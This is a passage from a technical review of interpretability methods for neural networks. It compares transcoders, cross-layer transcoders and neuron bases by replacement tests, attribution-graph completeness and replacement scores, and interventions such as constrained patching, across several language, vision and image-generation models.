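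*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes "reconstruction", how well a dictionary approximates each MLP's output, from "replacement", how well the whole swapped model approximates the original, measured by KL divergence and top-token accuracy. It compares transcoders with sparsified MLPs, which keep the model's own neurons. The transcoders fall between two of the neuron variants on reconstruction error but are substantially worse than all of them on KL divergence, so ranking the methods by reconstruction would give the wrong order for replacement. One plausible reason is that the learned corrections in the study were trained on a KL penalty as well as on reconstruction error, which directly optimized them for what the replacement test measures.

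### Replacing one layer, several or all

Two studies of Pythia, a family of open language models, show the ends of the range. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), replacing a single MLP in the 160-million-parameter model with a transcoder raised the loss to that of a checkpoint trained on about 25% of the data. This is less severe than it sounds, because loss falls slowly late in training, so a modest increase can match the loss of a much earlier checkpoint. The 25% estimate is rough because the checkpoints' loss on these prompts didn't fall steadily. The study covered only one MLP, on the expectation that rewriting all of them would probably make the model unusable.

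*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) did replace every MLP, in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that other researchers had adapted to identify cell types. The validation loss was 2.48 for the original, 4.63 with transcoders and 12.67 with the MLPs removed. By the common measure of "loss recovered", the transcoders restored 79% of what the MLPs contributed:

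$$\frac{12.67 - 4.63}{12.67 - 2.48} \approx 0.79$$

That number makes the transcoders look better than they are, because the baseline is easy to beat. Without its MLPs, the model does worse than a uniform guess over Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which would have a loss of about 10.8 (assuming the losses are in nats, the usual unit). With the transcoders swapped in, the loss is still 2.15 higher than the original model's, so the swapped model gives the correct token, on a geometric average, about a ninth of the probability that the original gives it. These transcoders were trained on only 60 million tokens, so better ones might increase the loss less.

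The clearest results for the steps in between come from research on images. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* The version they used processes images with a 12-layer vision transformer, which treats patches of the image as tokens. An extra "class token" gathers information from the patches, and its final state represents the whole image. The model classifies an image by finding the class description closest to that state.

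The researchers trained CLTs on clean activations, then replaced larger and larger blocks of MLPs, extending each block back from the last layer. Each replaced layer received the errors from the replaced layers before it. The table gives classification accuracy in percent for the ViT-B/32 version, with 128 active features per layer and token.

| MLPs replaced, at all tokens | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
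|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65 | 43.12 | 80.42 |
| Last 2 | 61.20 | 43.10 | 80.58 |
| Last 5 | 62.08 | 43.10 | 80.44 |
| Last 9 | 54.84 | 41.34 | 75.36 |
| All 12 | 51.12 | 39.12 | 68.90 |

Replacing the last five MLPs lowers accuracy by almost nothing, but replacing all 12 lowers it by 4 to 11.5 points. The loss doesn't follow the reconstruction error of the individual layers. On CIFAR-100, the hardest layers to reconstruct are around layers 7 to 9 (counting from 0), where the dictionary leaves about 14% of the variance unexplained, yet these are all among the last five. The larger loss appears only when the replaced block extends into earlier layers, including layer 0, where at most 4% is unexplained. Errors that compound as they pass forward through the layers would produce this pattern.

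The architecture explains some of the late layers' resilience. The classification depends only on the class token, which receives nothing from the patches after the last attention layer. Errors in the last MLP's patch outputs therefore can't affect the classification, and errors in the previous MLP's patch outputs can affect it only through the last attention layer. The experiment also can't separate the effect of how many layers are replaced from the effect of their position, because every larger block also starts earlier.

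Replacing the MLPs at the class token alone, even in all 12 layers, left accuracy at or slightly above the original model's on all three datasets. This test is much milder because the patches keep their original MLPs, so the class token still receives undamaged information from them at every layer.

Accuracy is also a looser test than agreement with the original model. A model with replaced layers may have the same accuracy but get different images right, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose slightly when the dictionary replaced five layers. These CLTs also had 128 active features per layer, about 25 times as many as Anthropic's 18-layer dictionary. The results therefore don't show that CLTs suit images better than text.

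The ViT results add to the evidence that measuring reconstruction error is no substitute for a replacement test. On ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches than ViT-B/32, two CLTs trained on CIFAR-100 with different activation functions each explained about 93.7% of the variance. Replacing all 12 layers lowered accuracy by 3.5 points with one and 7.2 with the other. The advantage of CLTs over PLTs in language models also didn't carry over to vision. When all the layers of ViT-B/32 were replaced, PLTs scored between 0.4 and 2.8 points higher than CLTs on all three datasets.

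### An image generator

*DifFRACT* ran a replacement test on the "schnell" version of FLUX.1, an image generator from Black Forest Labs. The model starts from noise and takes four denoising steps, each of which runs the whole network, so errors can compound across both layers and steps.

The test simultaneously replaced all 32 MLPs that had transcoders, one for the image stream and one for the text stream in each of the first 16 blocks. Three more two-stream blocks and 38 blocks that process image and text together kept their original computation. Individual transcoders had normalised errors of 4–30% in the image stream and 0.1–1.1% in the text stream.

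On 512 prompts, *DifFRACT* compared the original model's final latents with those of the model with dictionaries swapped in. These latents are the compressed representations that a decoder turns into pixels. The two models' latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.784 (median 0.796) and an average mean squared difference of 0.479 (median 0.431). For two latents of equal length, a cosine of 0.784 corresponds to a squared difference of about 43% of either one's squared length. In ten example pairs, the swapped model kept the overall composition and the placement of objects, and differed mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. *DifFRACT* concludes that its dictionaries are faithful enough for circuit analysis.

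The examples support that for broad features of a picture, but the averages are hard to judge without a baseline, such as the similarity that remains when the 32 MLPs contribute nothing. Another result in the study gives a partial reference point. The error-corrected local replacement model should match the original exactly except for rounding differences, yet using it at only the first denoising step led to a final similarity of 0.985. The generator therefore amplifies tiny discrepancies, but far too little to explain a drop to 0.784.

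### Training on the errors that reach the output

Standard dictionary training ignores how an error affects later layers. A dictionary could learn to preserve the model's output better if its training took these effects into account, as the fine-tuning of GPT-2's skip transcoders did in the previous section. That fine-tuning made the replacement model more accurate without shrinking the per-layer errors, so the improvement must have come from shifting the errors to where they affected the output less.

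Someone who trains this way has to decide what each layer's encoder should see. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three protocols:

- clean-input, in which every encoder reads the original model's residual stream even though all the MLPs are replaced;
- error-propagating, in which each encoder reads a stream that contains the errors of earlier layers, as in an ordinary swap;
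- single-layer, which replaces one MLP at a time and leaves the rest of the model alone.

The study trained PLTs and CLTs on the KL divergence of the output to match the objective of VPD, the competing method it evaluates. It then scored every dictionary under all three protocols. A dictionary that reproduced each MLP's computation exactly would score similarly under all of them, so a large gap between its scores is a warning sign, particularly if the dictionary does well only under the conditions it was trained in.

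End-to-end training can produce such a gap because it rewards the right output regardless of how the layers produce it. An early layer can introduce an error that a later layer learns to correct. The full swap then works, even though neither layer reproduces what the MLP it replaced did.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* tested whether later adapters correct the errors of earlier ones in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The adapters use transcoders to approximate what fine-tuning changed in the MLPs. The paper replaced only the first $k$ layers, only the last $k$, or a single layer with adapter layers, and the KL divergence was always lower than when every layer was replaced. If later adapters had been correcting earlier ones, replacing only the early layers could have made the output worse than replacing every layer, because nothing would have corrected the early errors.

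This result depended on an extra training term that the study calls a bridging loss. Without it, the KL divergence under partial replacement rose substantially while the error in the hidden states stayed low, so measuring only the hidden states would have missed the problem. The setting was also favourable, because the adapters had to supply only the difference between two related models, not the whole of each MLP.

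Another approach is to train directly on a score from the attribution graph. Draye and colleagues tried this with the replacement score and found the results unstable and noisy, so their library still minimises reconstruction error as a proxy. Any downstream measure is a weaker test once the dictionary has trained on it. For example, a low KL divergence is less surprising, and weaker evidence about the mechanism, when the dictionary was trained to minimise it.

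### What a swap can settle

A successful swap is evidence that the features are sufficient to produce the behaviour without the error terms. The evidence is strong because a single fault at any layer or token can make the output wrong. The local replacement model's match is not evidence of sufficiency, because it is guaranteed.

Even so, the evidence covers the features only as a group. A poor dictionary would also pass when the prediction hardly needs the MLPs, such as when attention can copy the next word of a phrase from earlier in the prompt. Running the model with its MLPs removed would identify those cases. The swap also uses every active feature, while a published diagram shows a small selection. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure whether their diagrams are sufficient, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as one that recognises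 a maths problem.

A failed swap is harder to interpret. On a 20-token prompt, the 18-layer model's dictionary makes 340 reconstruction errors, one for each MLP and token. The failure could come from one of them or from many small ones. Adding the true errors back one at a time would find a single culprit, but if the output needed two corrections, neither would restore it alone. The output could be the same wrong token whether the explanation is nearly complete, with one feature missing from a chain, or has the wrong mechanism throughout. To find where the explanation fails, a researcher has to trace which features depend on which errors. An attribution graph records those connections in the edges from its error nodes.

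## Graph scores: how much is explained across dictionaries, prompts and tasks

The completeness score counts the direct input each node gets from sources other than error, while the replacement score counts only influence that traces all the way back to the input tokens. Replacement scores range from 0.37 to about 0.8. Some of that range reflects real differences between dictionaries, and some comes from how researchers choose prompts, prune graphs and average the results.

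### Two dictionaries on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues scored graphs for the 18-layer model on only 260 prompts, because generating graphs takes a lot of compute. The prompts come from the same filtered Pile text as the swap test, and several of the published samples read like patents. For example, one ends "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the model has to predict "coupled". Switching from PLTs to CLTs raised the average unpruned scores more than any other change they tried. Larger dictionaries also helped, with diminishing returns.

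These averages appear only in plots. The exact scores that Ameisen and colleagues print for the two dictionary types belong to a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", a stock phrase from US patent correspondence that the model completes with "telephone". Completeness is 0.80 with the CLT and 0.78 with PLTs, but replacement is 0.61 and 0.37. (Both dictionaries have 10 million features.)

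The two dictionaries have about the same completeness on this prompt, but 63% of the influence on the output ends at an error node in the PLT graph, compared with 39% in the CLT graph. Roughly three quarters of that gap comes from the PLT graph's longer paths, which average about 2.9 steps back from the output, compared with 1.9 for the CLT. The rest comes from slightly more error at each step. If the PLT graph kept its longer paths but matched the CLT's completeness, its replacement score would rise only to about 0.43.

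The average path lengths of 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for PLTs also come from one graph each, but on a different prompt, the Copenhagen analogy. For the evaluation prompts, Ameisen and colleagues plot a curve instead. At each length $\ell$, the curve shows how much of the tokens' influence reaches the output in at most $\ell$ steps:

$$\text{share}(\ell) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{e}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} \left(A^{i}\right)_{t,e}$$

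Here $e$ runs over the input tokens, $t$ is the output, $A$ is the matrix of rescaled edge weights and $R$ is the replacement score. Dividing by $R$ makes every curve end at 1, whether the dictionary traces 37% or 61% of the influence back to the tokens. Readers therefore need the replacement score to know how much of the computation a curve describes.

The CLT in this comparison also has roughly five times as many parameters as the PLTs for the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues report that CLTs still match or outperform PLTs at equal training compute, depending on the metric. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 by giving the PLTs four times as many features per layer, which roughly equalised the parameter counts. On 260 curated prompts, CLTs generally had higher replacement scores at the same sparsity, but they describe PLTs as "not dramatically worse". The 0.24 gap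 on the telephone prompt therefore does not reliably predict how much a CLT would gain over PLTs on another model with the same parameter count or training compute.

### What pruning does to a score

Researchers usually publish a pruned graph, and pruning lowers the scores because the discarded nodes count as error. Ameisen and colleagues measure this drop on one acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

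| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning lowers completeness slowly at first. Going from 236 nodes to 137 lowers it by 0.04, or about 0.0004 per node removed. Going from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node, because the algorithm removes the least influential nodes first and only important ones remain. The pruning threshold is different from a graph score. At the default setting, the remaining nodes account for about 80% of the total influence, but only 70% of their input comes from nodes still in the graph.

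The series doesn't include replacement scores. They probably fall faster, as in the three-node example from the theory section, because a path counts toward replacement only if every node on it survives.

An unpruned score measures how well the dictionary covers the computation on a prompt, while a pruned score also depends on how much of the graph the researcher kept. Comparing a pruned score with an unpruned one can therefore reverse the ranking of two dictionaries. On the acronym prompt, moving from the 0.95 threshold to the default lowers completeness by 0.17 for the same dictionary. The two dictionaries on the telephone prompt differ by only 0.02, so an unpruned PLT graph could easily outscore a pruned CLT graph.

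Ameisen and colleagues don't say whether the telephone scores describe full graphs or the pruned ones they link to, so the scores are hard to compare with those from other papers. The comparison between the two dictionaries is still fair if they treated both the same way.

### Four dictionaries on the same prompts

Zhuo and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison. They trained four CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, each with 32,768 features per layer, that differ in how they choose which features to activate:

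- JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, and a penalty during training pushes the number of active features toward a target.
- Per-Layer TopK activates the 10 strongest features in each of the 36 layers.
- Cross-Layer TopK activates the 360 strongest features across all layers, so a difficult layer can have more than an easy one.
- Cross-Layer BatchTopK shares one budget across all layers and all the tokens in a training batch, then uses a fixed threshold for each feature once training is over.

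They scored all four on the same 100 held-out prompts, using graphs that include every active feature. A prompt qualified only if the next token was rare in the training corpus and didn't appear earlier in the prompt, and the model predicted it correctly with a cross-entropy above 0.2. (In nats, that is a probability below about 82%, close to the 80% limit in Anthropic's evaluation.) The table gives average graph scores and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which Zhuo and colleagues measured on a much larger validation set.

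| Version | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |

Cross-Layer TopK has the best graph scores. It beats Per-Layer TopK even though the two have the same number of active features and nearly the same average FVU. Sharing the feature budget across layers gives layer 16 an average of 14.4 active features and layer 36 only 0.9. This lowers the average FVU by only 0.57 percentage points but raises the replacement score by 0.04. At least on this measure, reducing error in the middle of the model helped more than the added error near the end hurt.

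JumpReLU has the worst FVU but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its score to the extra active features, 452 per token compared with 360, which give influence more paths that avoid error nodes. The target was 360, but the penalty weakens as training approaches the target, so the count stopped falling too early. Their explanation of the score is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, for example by training a JumpReLU version with 360 active features per token.

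Cross-Layer BatchTopK complicates that explanation. It has practically the same replacement score as Per-Layer TopK, despite having 20% fewer active features and a higher FVU. If only the number of active features mattered, it should have scored lower. BatchTopK also shifts active features toward the middle layers, and placing them where they are needed may compensate for having fewer. JumpReLU shifts them more strongly, with between 1.35 and 28.49 active features per layer, so allocation may also partly explain its second place.

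The smallest differences may be noise. Zhuo and colleagues publish averages without a measure of spread. If the difference between two dictionaries had a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts, the standard error of the average difference over 100 prompts would be 0.01. An advantage of 0.04 would then be four standard errors, but JumpReLU's 0.012 lead over Per-Layer TopK would be only 1.2.

JumpReLU's poor reconstruction here also conflicts with Lindsey and colleagues' GPT-2 results, in which JumpReLU gave the best CLTs. They used a different sparsity penalty and warned that JumpReLU needs careful tuning. In the Qwen JumpReLU version, 41.2% of features were dead (inactive for the last 250 training steps), compared with about 3% in the TopK versions. The poor reconstruction may therefore be due more to this training recipe than to JumpReLU in general.

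Completeness varies by only 0.013 across these four dictionaries, but small differences matter when paths are long. The ratio of (1 − average replacement score) to (1 − average completeness) is between 3.8 and 4.0 for all four. Their graphs therefore have similar path lengths, and a gain of 0.01 in completeness corresponds to a gain of about 0.04 in replacement score. On the telephone prompt, by contrast, the PLT graph had much longer paths than the CLT graph.

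That ratio also shows why completeness scores from different papers are hard to compare. The best Qwen dictionary and Anthropic's CLT on the telephone prompt have almost the same replacement score (0.617 and 0.61), but their completeness scores are 0.902 and 0.80. The 36-layer Qwen model may need more steps, with less error at each. Its scores may also average over token and error nodes, which raises completeness. Neither possibility would mean the Qwen dictionary explains more of the output.

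Larger dictionaries would reduce the error slowly. Zhuo and colleagues trained Cross-Layer TopK with 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer and budgets of 5 to 20 active features per layer. Each doubling of dictionary size cut FVU by about 11% of its value, and each doubling of the budget cut it by about 9%. If both trends continued far outside the tested range, halving the error would take a dictionary about 76 times as large or about 200 times as many active features, and that many active features would defeat the purpose of a sparse dictionary.

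### Using the score as a training target

Draye and colleagues tried to train on the replacement score directly and found the training unstable, but they give no numbers and don't describe the objective they used. Their result is a reason for caution and only weak evidence that the approach can't work.

The score would be a difficult training target. It uses absolute values, so its slope changes abruptly when an edge passes through zero. It divides each edge by the total going into its target node, so a small change in one large edge changes the shares of all the others. Features also switch on and off during training, which adds and removes whole paths. Training on the score would also take a lot of compute, because each graph covers only one prompt. Zhuo and colleagues call 100 prompts a substantial evaluation, whereas they trained their dictionaries on 3.2 billion tokens.

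A stable version of the objective might still reward the wrong thing, such as splitting a small net effect into large features that mostly cancel. Ameisen and colleagues say they don't treat the graph scores as fundamental quantities to optimise. They use them to track improvements between dictionaries and to flag prompts where the method performs poorly.

### Comparing tasks

How well the method performs on a prompt may depend on the task as well as the dictionary. Testing whether graphs explain arithmetic better than factual recall requires scores for both from the same model and dictionary. The scores below come from several models, and most describe a single prompt or an unspecified set of prompts.

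| Model and dictionary | Prompts | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, CLT | one stock phrase | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 18-layer model, PLTs | the same phrase | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 18-layer model | one acronym, default pruning | not given | 0.70 |
| GPT-2, CLT | one antonym | 0.77 | not given |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, CLTs | not described | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Cross-Layer TopK | average of 100 filtered prompts | 0.617 | 0.902 |

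The GPT-2 figures come from Draye and colleagues, whose antonym prompt is 'The opposite of "large" is'. This prompt has a higher replacement score than the patent phrase, but that doesn't show antonyms are easier to explain, because GPT-2 has 12 layers and a different group trained its dictionary on different text. The Qwen average is also lower than the approximate average for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, although all these dictionaries leave between 20% and 30% of the variance unexplained. The smaller models may be easier to trace, or the prompts may have been easier. Draye and colleagues don't describe the prompts behind their average, so we can't tell which from their scores.

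Ameisen and colleagues have the material for a better comparison. Besides the 260 evaluation prompts, they published a curated set meant to exercise basic capabilities, including factual recall, analogy, memorisation, arithmetic, multilingual text and in-context learning. The set includes "5 + 3 =", a line of Python to complete, and the same fact about Michael Jordan's sport in English and French. The Michael Jordan pair would be especially useful because only the language changes. Ameisen and colleagues link to a CLT graph and a PLT graph for every curated prompt, but they don't list scores beside them.

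Even on a single model, scores could differ between tasks for several reasons, including the text the dictionary was trained on. Draye and colleagues trained their Llama dictionary on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, which is mostly English web pages. If that dictionary scored badly on a French or Python prompt, the cause might be unfamiliar text rather than anything about translation or programming. Zhuo and colleagues used a broader mixture of pretraining text, worked-out reasoning and instruction following, in a ratio of 5:2:1, but they report only one average across all of it.

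The score also depends on how the model solves the task, however good the dictionary is. A problem with several intermediate steps gives a trace more chances to reach an error node. Copying a word from earlier in the prompt may take only one or two steps, mostly through attention heads whose patterns the graph doesn't explain. Copying could therefore rank near the top by replacement score while its graphs explained little of interest. The filter Zhuo and colleagues used removes many such cases because it excludes tokens that already appear in the prompt.

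Programs often trace back from a limited number of features and may count the rest as error, which is a problem for long prompts. The limit of 7,500 features that Hanna and Ameisen used would cover every active feature in a prompt of about 85 tokens if each token had 88 active features, as in Anthropic's 18-layer dictionary, but only about 21 tokens if each had 360. Influence is concentrated in a small share of the features, so the loss is smaller than these counts suggest, but a long prompt can still score lower than a short one even if the dictionary represents each token equally well.

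The best evidence on unusual text is a single extreme case, an obfuscated request for malware. Almost all the nodes on its garbled tokens were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the prompt was too unlike the dictionary's training data. Measuring how quickly scores fall as text becomes less typical would require many prompts that depart from ordinary spelling or format by known amounts, all scored with the same dictionary and pruning.

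### Graphs made of the model's own neurons

A graph built from all the model's neurons has no reconstruction error, but it is unclear whether such a graph can be small enough to read.

Ameisen and colleagues included neurons in their comparison, but set every neuron below an activation threshold to zero because strongly active neurons tend to be easier to interpret. For the graph evaluation, they chose the threshold at which the remaining neurons were about as interpretable, by automated measures, as features from their smallest dictionaries. On their measures of dictionary quality, both CLTs and PLTs did substantially better than neurons at any threshold.

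The main advantage of neurons is that together they add up to the MLP output. This baseline loses that advantage by discarding the weaker neurons, which leaves an error much like a dictionary's. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that Ameisen and colleagues didn't report a simpler test, which would use the same tracing method with all the neurons in place of the CLT.

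Completeness and replacement scores can't settle the comparison either, because a graph that includes every neuron has no error nodes. Both scores would be 1 before pruning, even if none of the neurons were interpretable. Arora and colleagues instead measured how few neurons or SAE features they could keep without changing the model's behaviour.

Their main test uses subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should prefer "have" to "has". There are four sentence templates, each with 300 pairs of singular and plural examples for finding a circuit and 40 more for testing it. The researchers rank the nodes by their estimated effect on the choice of verb and keep the top $k$. They replace the activation of every other node with its average over the dataset. Circuit faithfulness is then

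$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node replaced. If the difference is 5 in the full model, 1 with everything replaced and 4.6 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. Arora and colleagues also report a "completeness" score, but it has nothing to do with error nodes. It applies the same formula to the model with the circuit removed, and the best result is 0, meaning that nothing outside the circuit can do the task.

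About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures, in a model with roughly 459,000 neurons at each token position. Neuron circuits were therefore about as small as circuits built from the features of SAEs trained on MLP outputs. Earlier comparisons had found neurons much less efficient, and two changes account for the difference.

The first concerns what counts as a neuron. Earlier work used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector. Arora and colleagues used the numbers between the MLP's two matrices, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that the nonlinear function encourages the model to give each of these numbers its own role, because it acts on each one separately. Nothing in the architecture encourages this for the output coordinates.

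The second change was a better method for ranking neurons. The standard method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between two inputs. With it, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Another method, RelP, removed this difference. It freezes the attention patterns, the normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinear function, then takes one gradient through the simplified model. Tests of the resulting circuits still run on the original model. SAEs' earlier advantage therefore came partly from a ranking method that worked poorly on neurons.

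Neurons in Llama need one more adjustment, because each neuron's activation is the product of two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose those quantities are 3 and 2, so the activation is 6. Multiplying each quantity by its gradient assigns 6 to each, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradients, so each quantity gets 3 and the total is 6. The equal split is a convention, because the model doesn't determine which quantity deserves more credit. A neuron graph can therefore have exact activations and still depend on how credit is divided among its edges.

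The edges were also harder to reduce than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, RelP needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness. A circuit with few enough neurons to list may still have far too many connections for a person to follow.

In the comparison with SAEs, Arora and colleagues let SAE circuits include error terms that ranked highly enough. One such term can carry everything the SAE missed at that point, so the SAE circuits could reach high faithfulness partly through nodes that nobody can interpret. This advantage for the SAEs makes the neurons' result more impressive. But the experiment didn't include transcoders or CLTs, and subject-verb agreement is a narrow task with only a few sentence patterns, so the result doesn't establish that neurons would match a CLT on a long or unfamiliar prompt.

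A second study in the same paper shows that a graph without reconstruction error can be harder to read. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and kept every neuron credited with at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. They then excluded 12 neurons by hand, which left 257. From these they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups resemble those that Anthropic found with a CLT in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

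The other 234 neurons met the same threshold but don't appear in the diagram. A researcher could examine them, since each one has inputs, outputs and an automatically generated description. In practice, though, the diagram leaves them unexplained, much as it would pruned features. Some of the selected neurons fit their groups loosely. One in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one in the "say Austin" group is words ending in "un".

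Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG*, automates grouping the neurons and describing the groups, but a sensible description isn't enough to show what a group does. In the Dallas example, the researchers strengthened or suppressed each of the six groups. This changed the model's top answer for five of them, but not for the "state" group, which had six neurons and a plausible label.

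## Interventions: testing the graph's predictions on the original model

A graph with high completeness and replacement scores can still be wrong about the original model. To check, a researcher can change a feature in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph. If the graph shows a "Texas" feature activating a "say Austin" feature, suppressing "Texas" should weaken "say Austin" and make "Austin" a less likely answer. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean the degree to which a perturbation has the same effects in the local replacement model as in the original. In their measurements, the two models agreed fairly well one layer after a perturbation and much less well many layers later.

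### Why the two models respond differently

When someone changes a feature, the error terms in the local replacement model stay fixed, but the original model's MLPs recompute their full output from the changed residual stream, including the part that the dictionary misses.

Take one layer and add a perturbation $\delta$ to the stream $x$ that enters it. The original MLP's output changes by $y(x+\delta) - y(x)$. The local replacement model recomputes its features but keeps the old error, so its output changes by $\hat{y}(x+\delta) - \hat{y}(x)$. Since $e = y - \hat{y}$, the gap between the two responses is

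$$\left[y(x+\delta) - y(x)\right] - \left[\hat{y}(x+\delta) - \hat{y}(x)\right] = e(x+\delta) - e(x)$$

The prediction is therefore off by however much the reconstruction error would have changed, so a large error does no harm if it stays the same. Even a small error can ruin the prediction if it changes. Suppose an MLP output has length 10 and its error has length 1, which is 1% of the squared size. A perturbation changes the output by a vector of length 1, and the new error is as long as the old one but points the opposite way. The error has then changed by 2, so the predicted change in the output is off by twice the length of the actual change, even though the dictionary reconstructs about 99% of the output both before and after the perturbation.

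A graph's prediction is a hypothesis about the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology, in that an explanation of the substitute applies to the original only if the substitute is faithful.

### Constrained patching

Ameisen and colleagues avoid changing a CLT feature by adding a multiple of its decoder vectors to the residual stream at each layer while the model runs, because this can count the feature's effect twice. Suppose a feature at layer 1 writes one unit to the MLP output at each of layers 2, 3 and 4, so removing it should remove three units. In the original model, layer 3 writes its unit because it reads the one from layer 2, and layer 4 because it reads the one from layer 3. If a researcher subtracts one unit at layer 2, layer 3 writes one unit less, and subtracting another unit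 there brings the loss to two. Layer 4 then writes two units less, and subtracting another brings its loss to three. The total is six units instead of three, and it would keep growing over more layers.

Constrained patching prevents this by fixing the MLP outputs in advance. The researcher runs the original model on the prompt and records its MLP outputs and attention patterns, then chooses a factor $M$ for the feature's activation $a$ and a last layer $L$ for the intervention. For every layer $k$ up to $L$ that the feature writes to, the new MLP output is

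$$\tilde{y}^{k} = y^{k} + (M - 1)\, a\, W_{\text{dec}}^{\to k}$$

The other MLP outputs in the range keep their recorded values. A factor of 0 removes the feature and a factor of −1 reverses its contribution. Because the formula starts from the true MLP output, the recorded reconstruction errors stay in place up to layer $L$. After layer $L$, the original model's MLPs run normally, with the attention patterns still frozen, so the experiment tests the graph's predictions against the original model.

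The drawback is having to choose $L$. A short range leaves out what the feature writes to later layers, while a long range blocks the feature's indirect effects because the MLPs inside it can't respond. If the range runs from layer 1 to layer 5, the intervention may change a feature at layer 3, but the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5 are fixed and can't pass that change on. If the range covered the whole model, every MLP output would be fixed, so the intervention wouldn't test any of the graph's predictions.

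Ameisen and colleagues show how this choice changes the result in the 18-layer model's graph for the acronym "DAG" for "National Digital Analytics Group". The "Analytics" features affect the output mostly through groups of features at layer 13 and beyond. The effect of suppressing "Analytics" should therefore level off before $L$ reaches layer 13, then shrink as the range includes more of the features that carry it.

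Their alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range layer by layer, then puts the resulting residual stream back into the original model at the end of the range. This includes indirect effects, at least as the dictionary represents them. But each layer encodes and decodes again, so errors cascade, and the intervention changes many features besides the chosen one. They prefer the constrained version for checking a particular edge.

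In the steering experiments of *DifFRACT*, the transcoder computes the output of the MLP whose feature the researchers scale, so the intervention also drops that MLP's error term. Comparing the result with the unmodified model therefore measures the combined effect of scaling the feature and dropping the error term. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) avoids this problem for SAE features. Its baseline run also passes the activations through the SAE but edits nothing, so reconstruction error affects both runs.

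### Predictions that can hardly fail

Some of a graph's predictions are almost certain to hold. Suppose feature A contributes 4 to feature B, which has a pre-activation of 5. Reversing A changes its contribution to −4, so B's pre-activation falls to −3 and B switches off. If the patching range runs up to B's layer and attention is frozen, A can affect B only through the linear map that gave the edge its weight, though normalisation could still rescale the result. Ameisen and colleagues describe such direct effects as "nearly forced", and as guaranteed when the range ends at the target's own layer. With a shorter range, some MLPs between A and B can still respond to the change, so the outcome is slightly less certain.

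The real test starts one step later, with B's effect on C. Suppose the graph has edges from B to C and from C to the output. The original MLP at B's layer reads the whole residual stream and doesn't use B, which is a dictionary feature. C will fall as predicted only if that MLP writes less in the direction of B's decoder vectors when A is removed. The same condition applies to C's effect on the output, at C's layer.

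So we learn little about the original model from finding that suppressing A reduces B, even if the reduction is large. An output feature's effect on its own token is also nearly guaranteed. If a feature writes directly in the direction of "Austin", amplifying it will raise the logit for "Austin" whether or not the model normally uses that feature to reach the answer.

### Three validation experiments

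Ameisen and colleagues ran three broader tests on the 18-layer model. To test effects on the output, they removed every feature in 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the change in next-token probabilities with KL divergence. They then correlated this change with three quantities on logarithmic scales: the feature's influence on the output, its direct edge to the output, and its activation. Influence predicted the effect best and activation worst. Since influence includes indirect paths and the direct edge doesn't, the ranking suggests that the indirect paths carry real information. They tried several patching ranges and reported the correlations, averaged over prompts, only in a plot.

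The test of feature pairs, also on 20 prompts, compared each feature's influence on every downstream feature with the relative change in that downstream feature when the source was removed. The average Spearman correlation was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it is 1 whenever larger influence always goes with a larger effect, whatever the sizes. The three example plots contain few pairs with high influence and no effect, or with low influence and a large effect.

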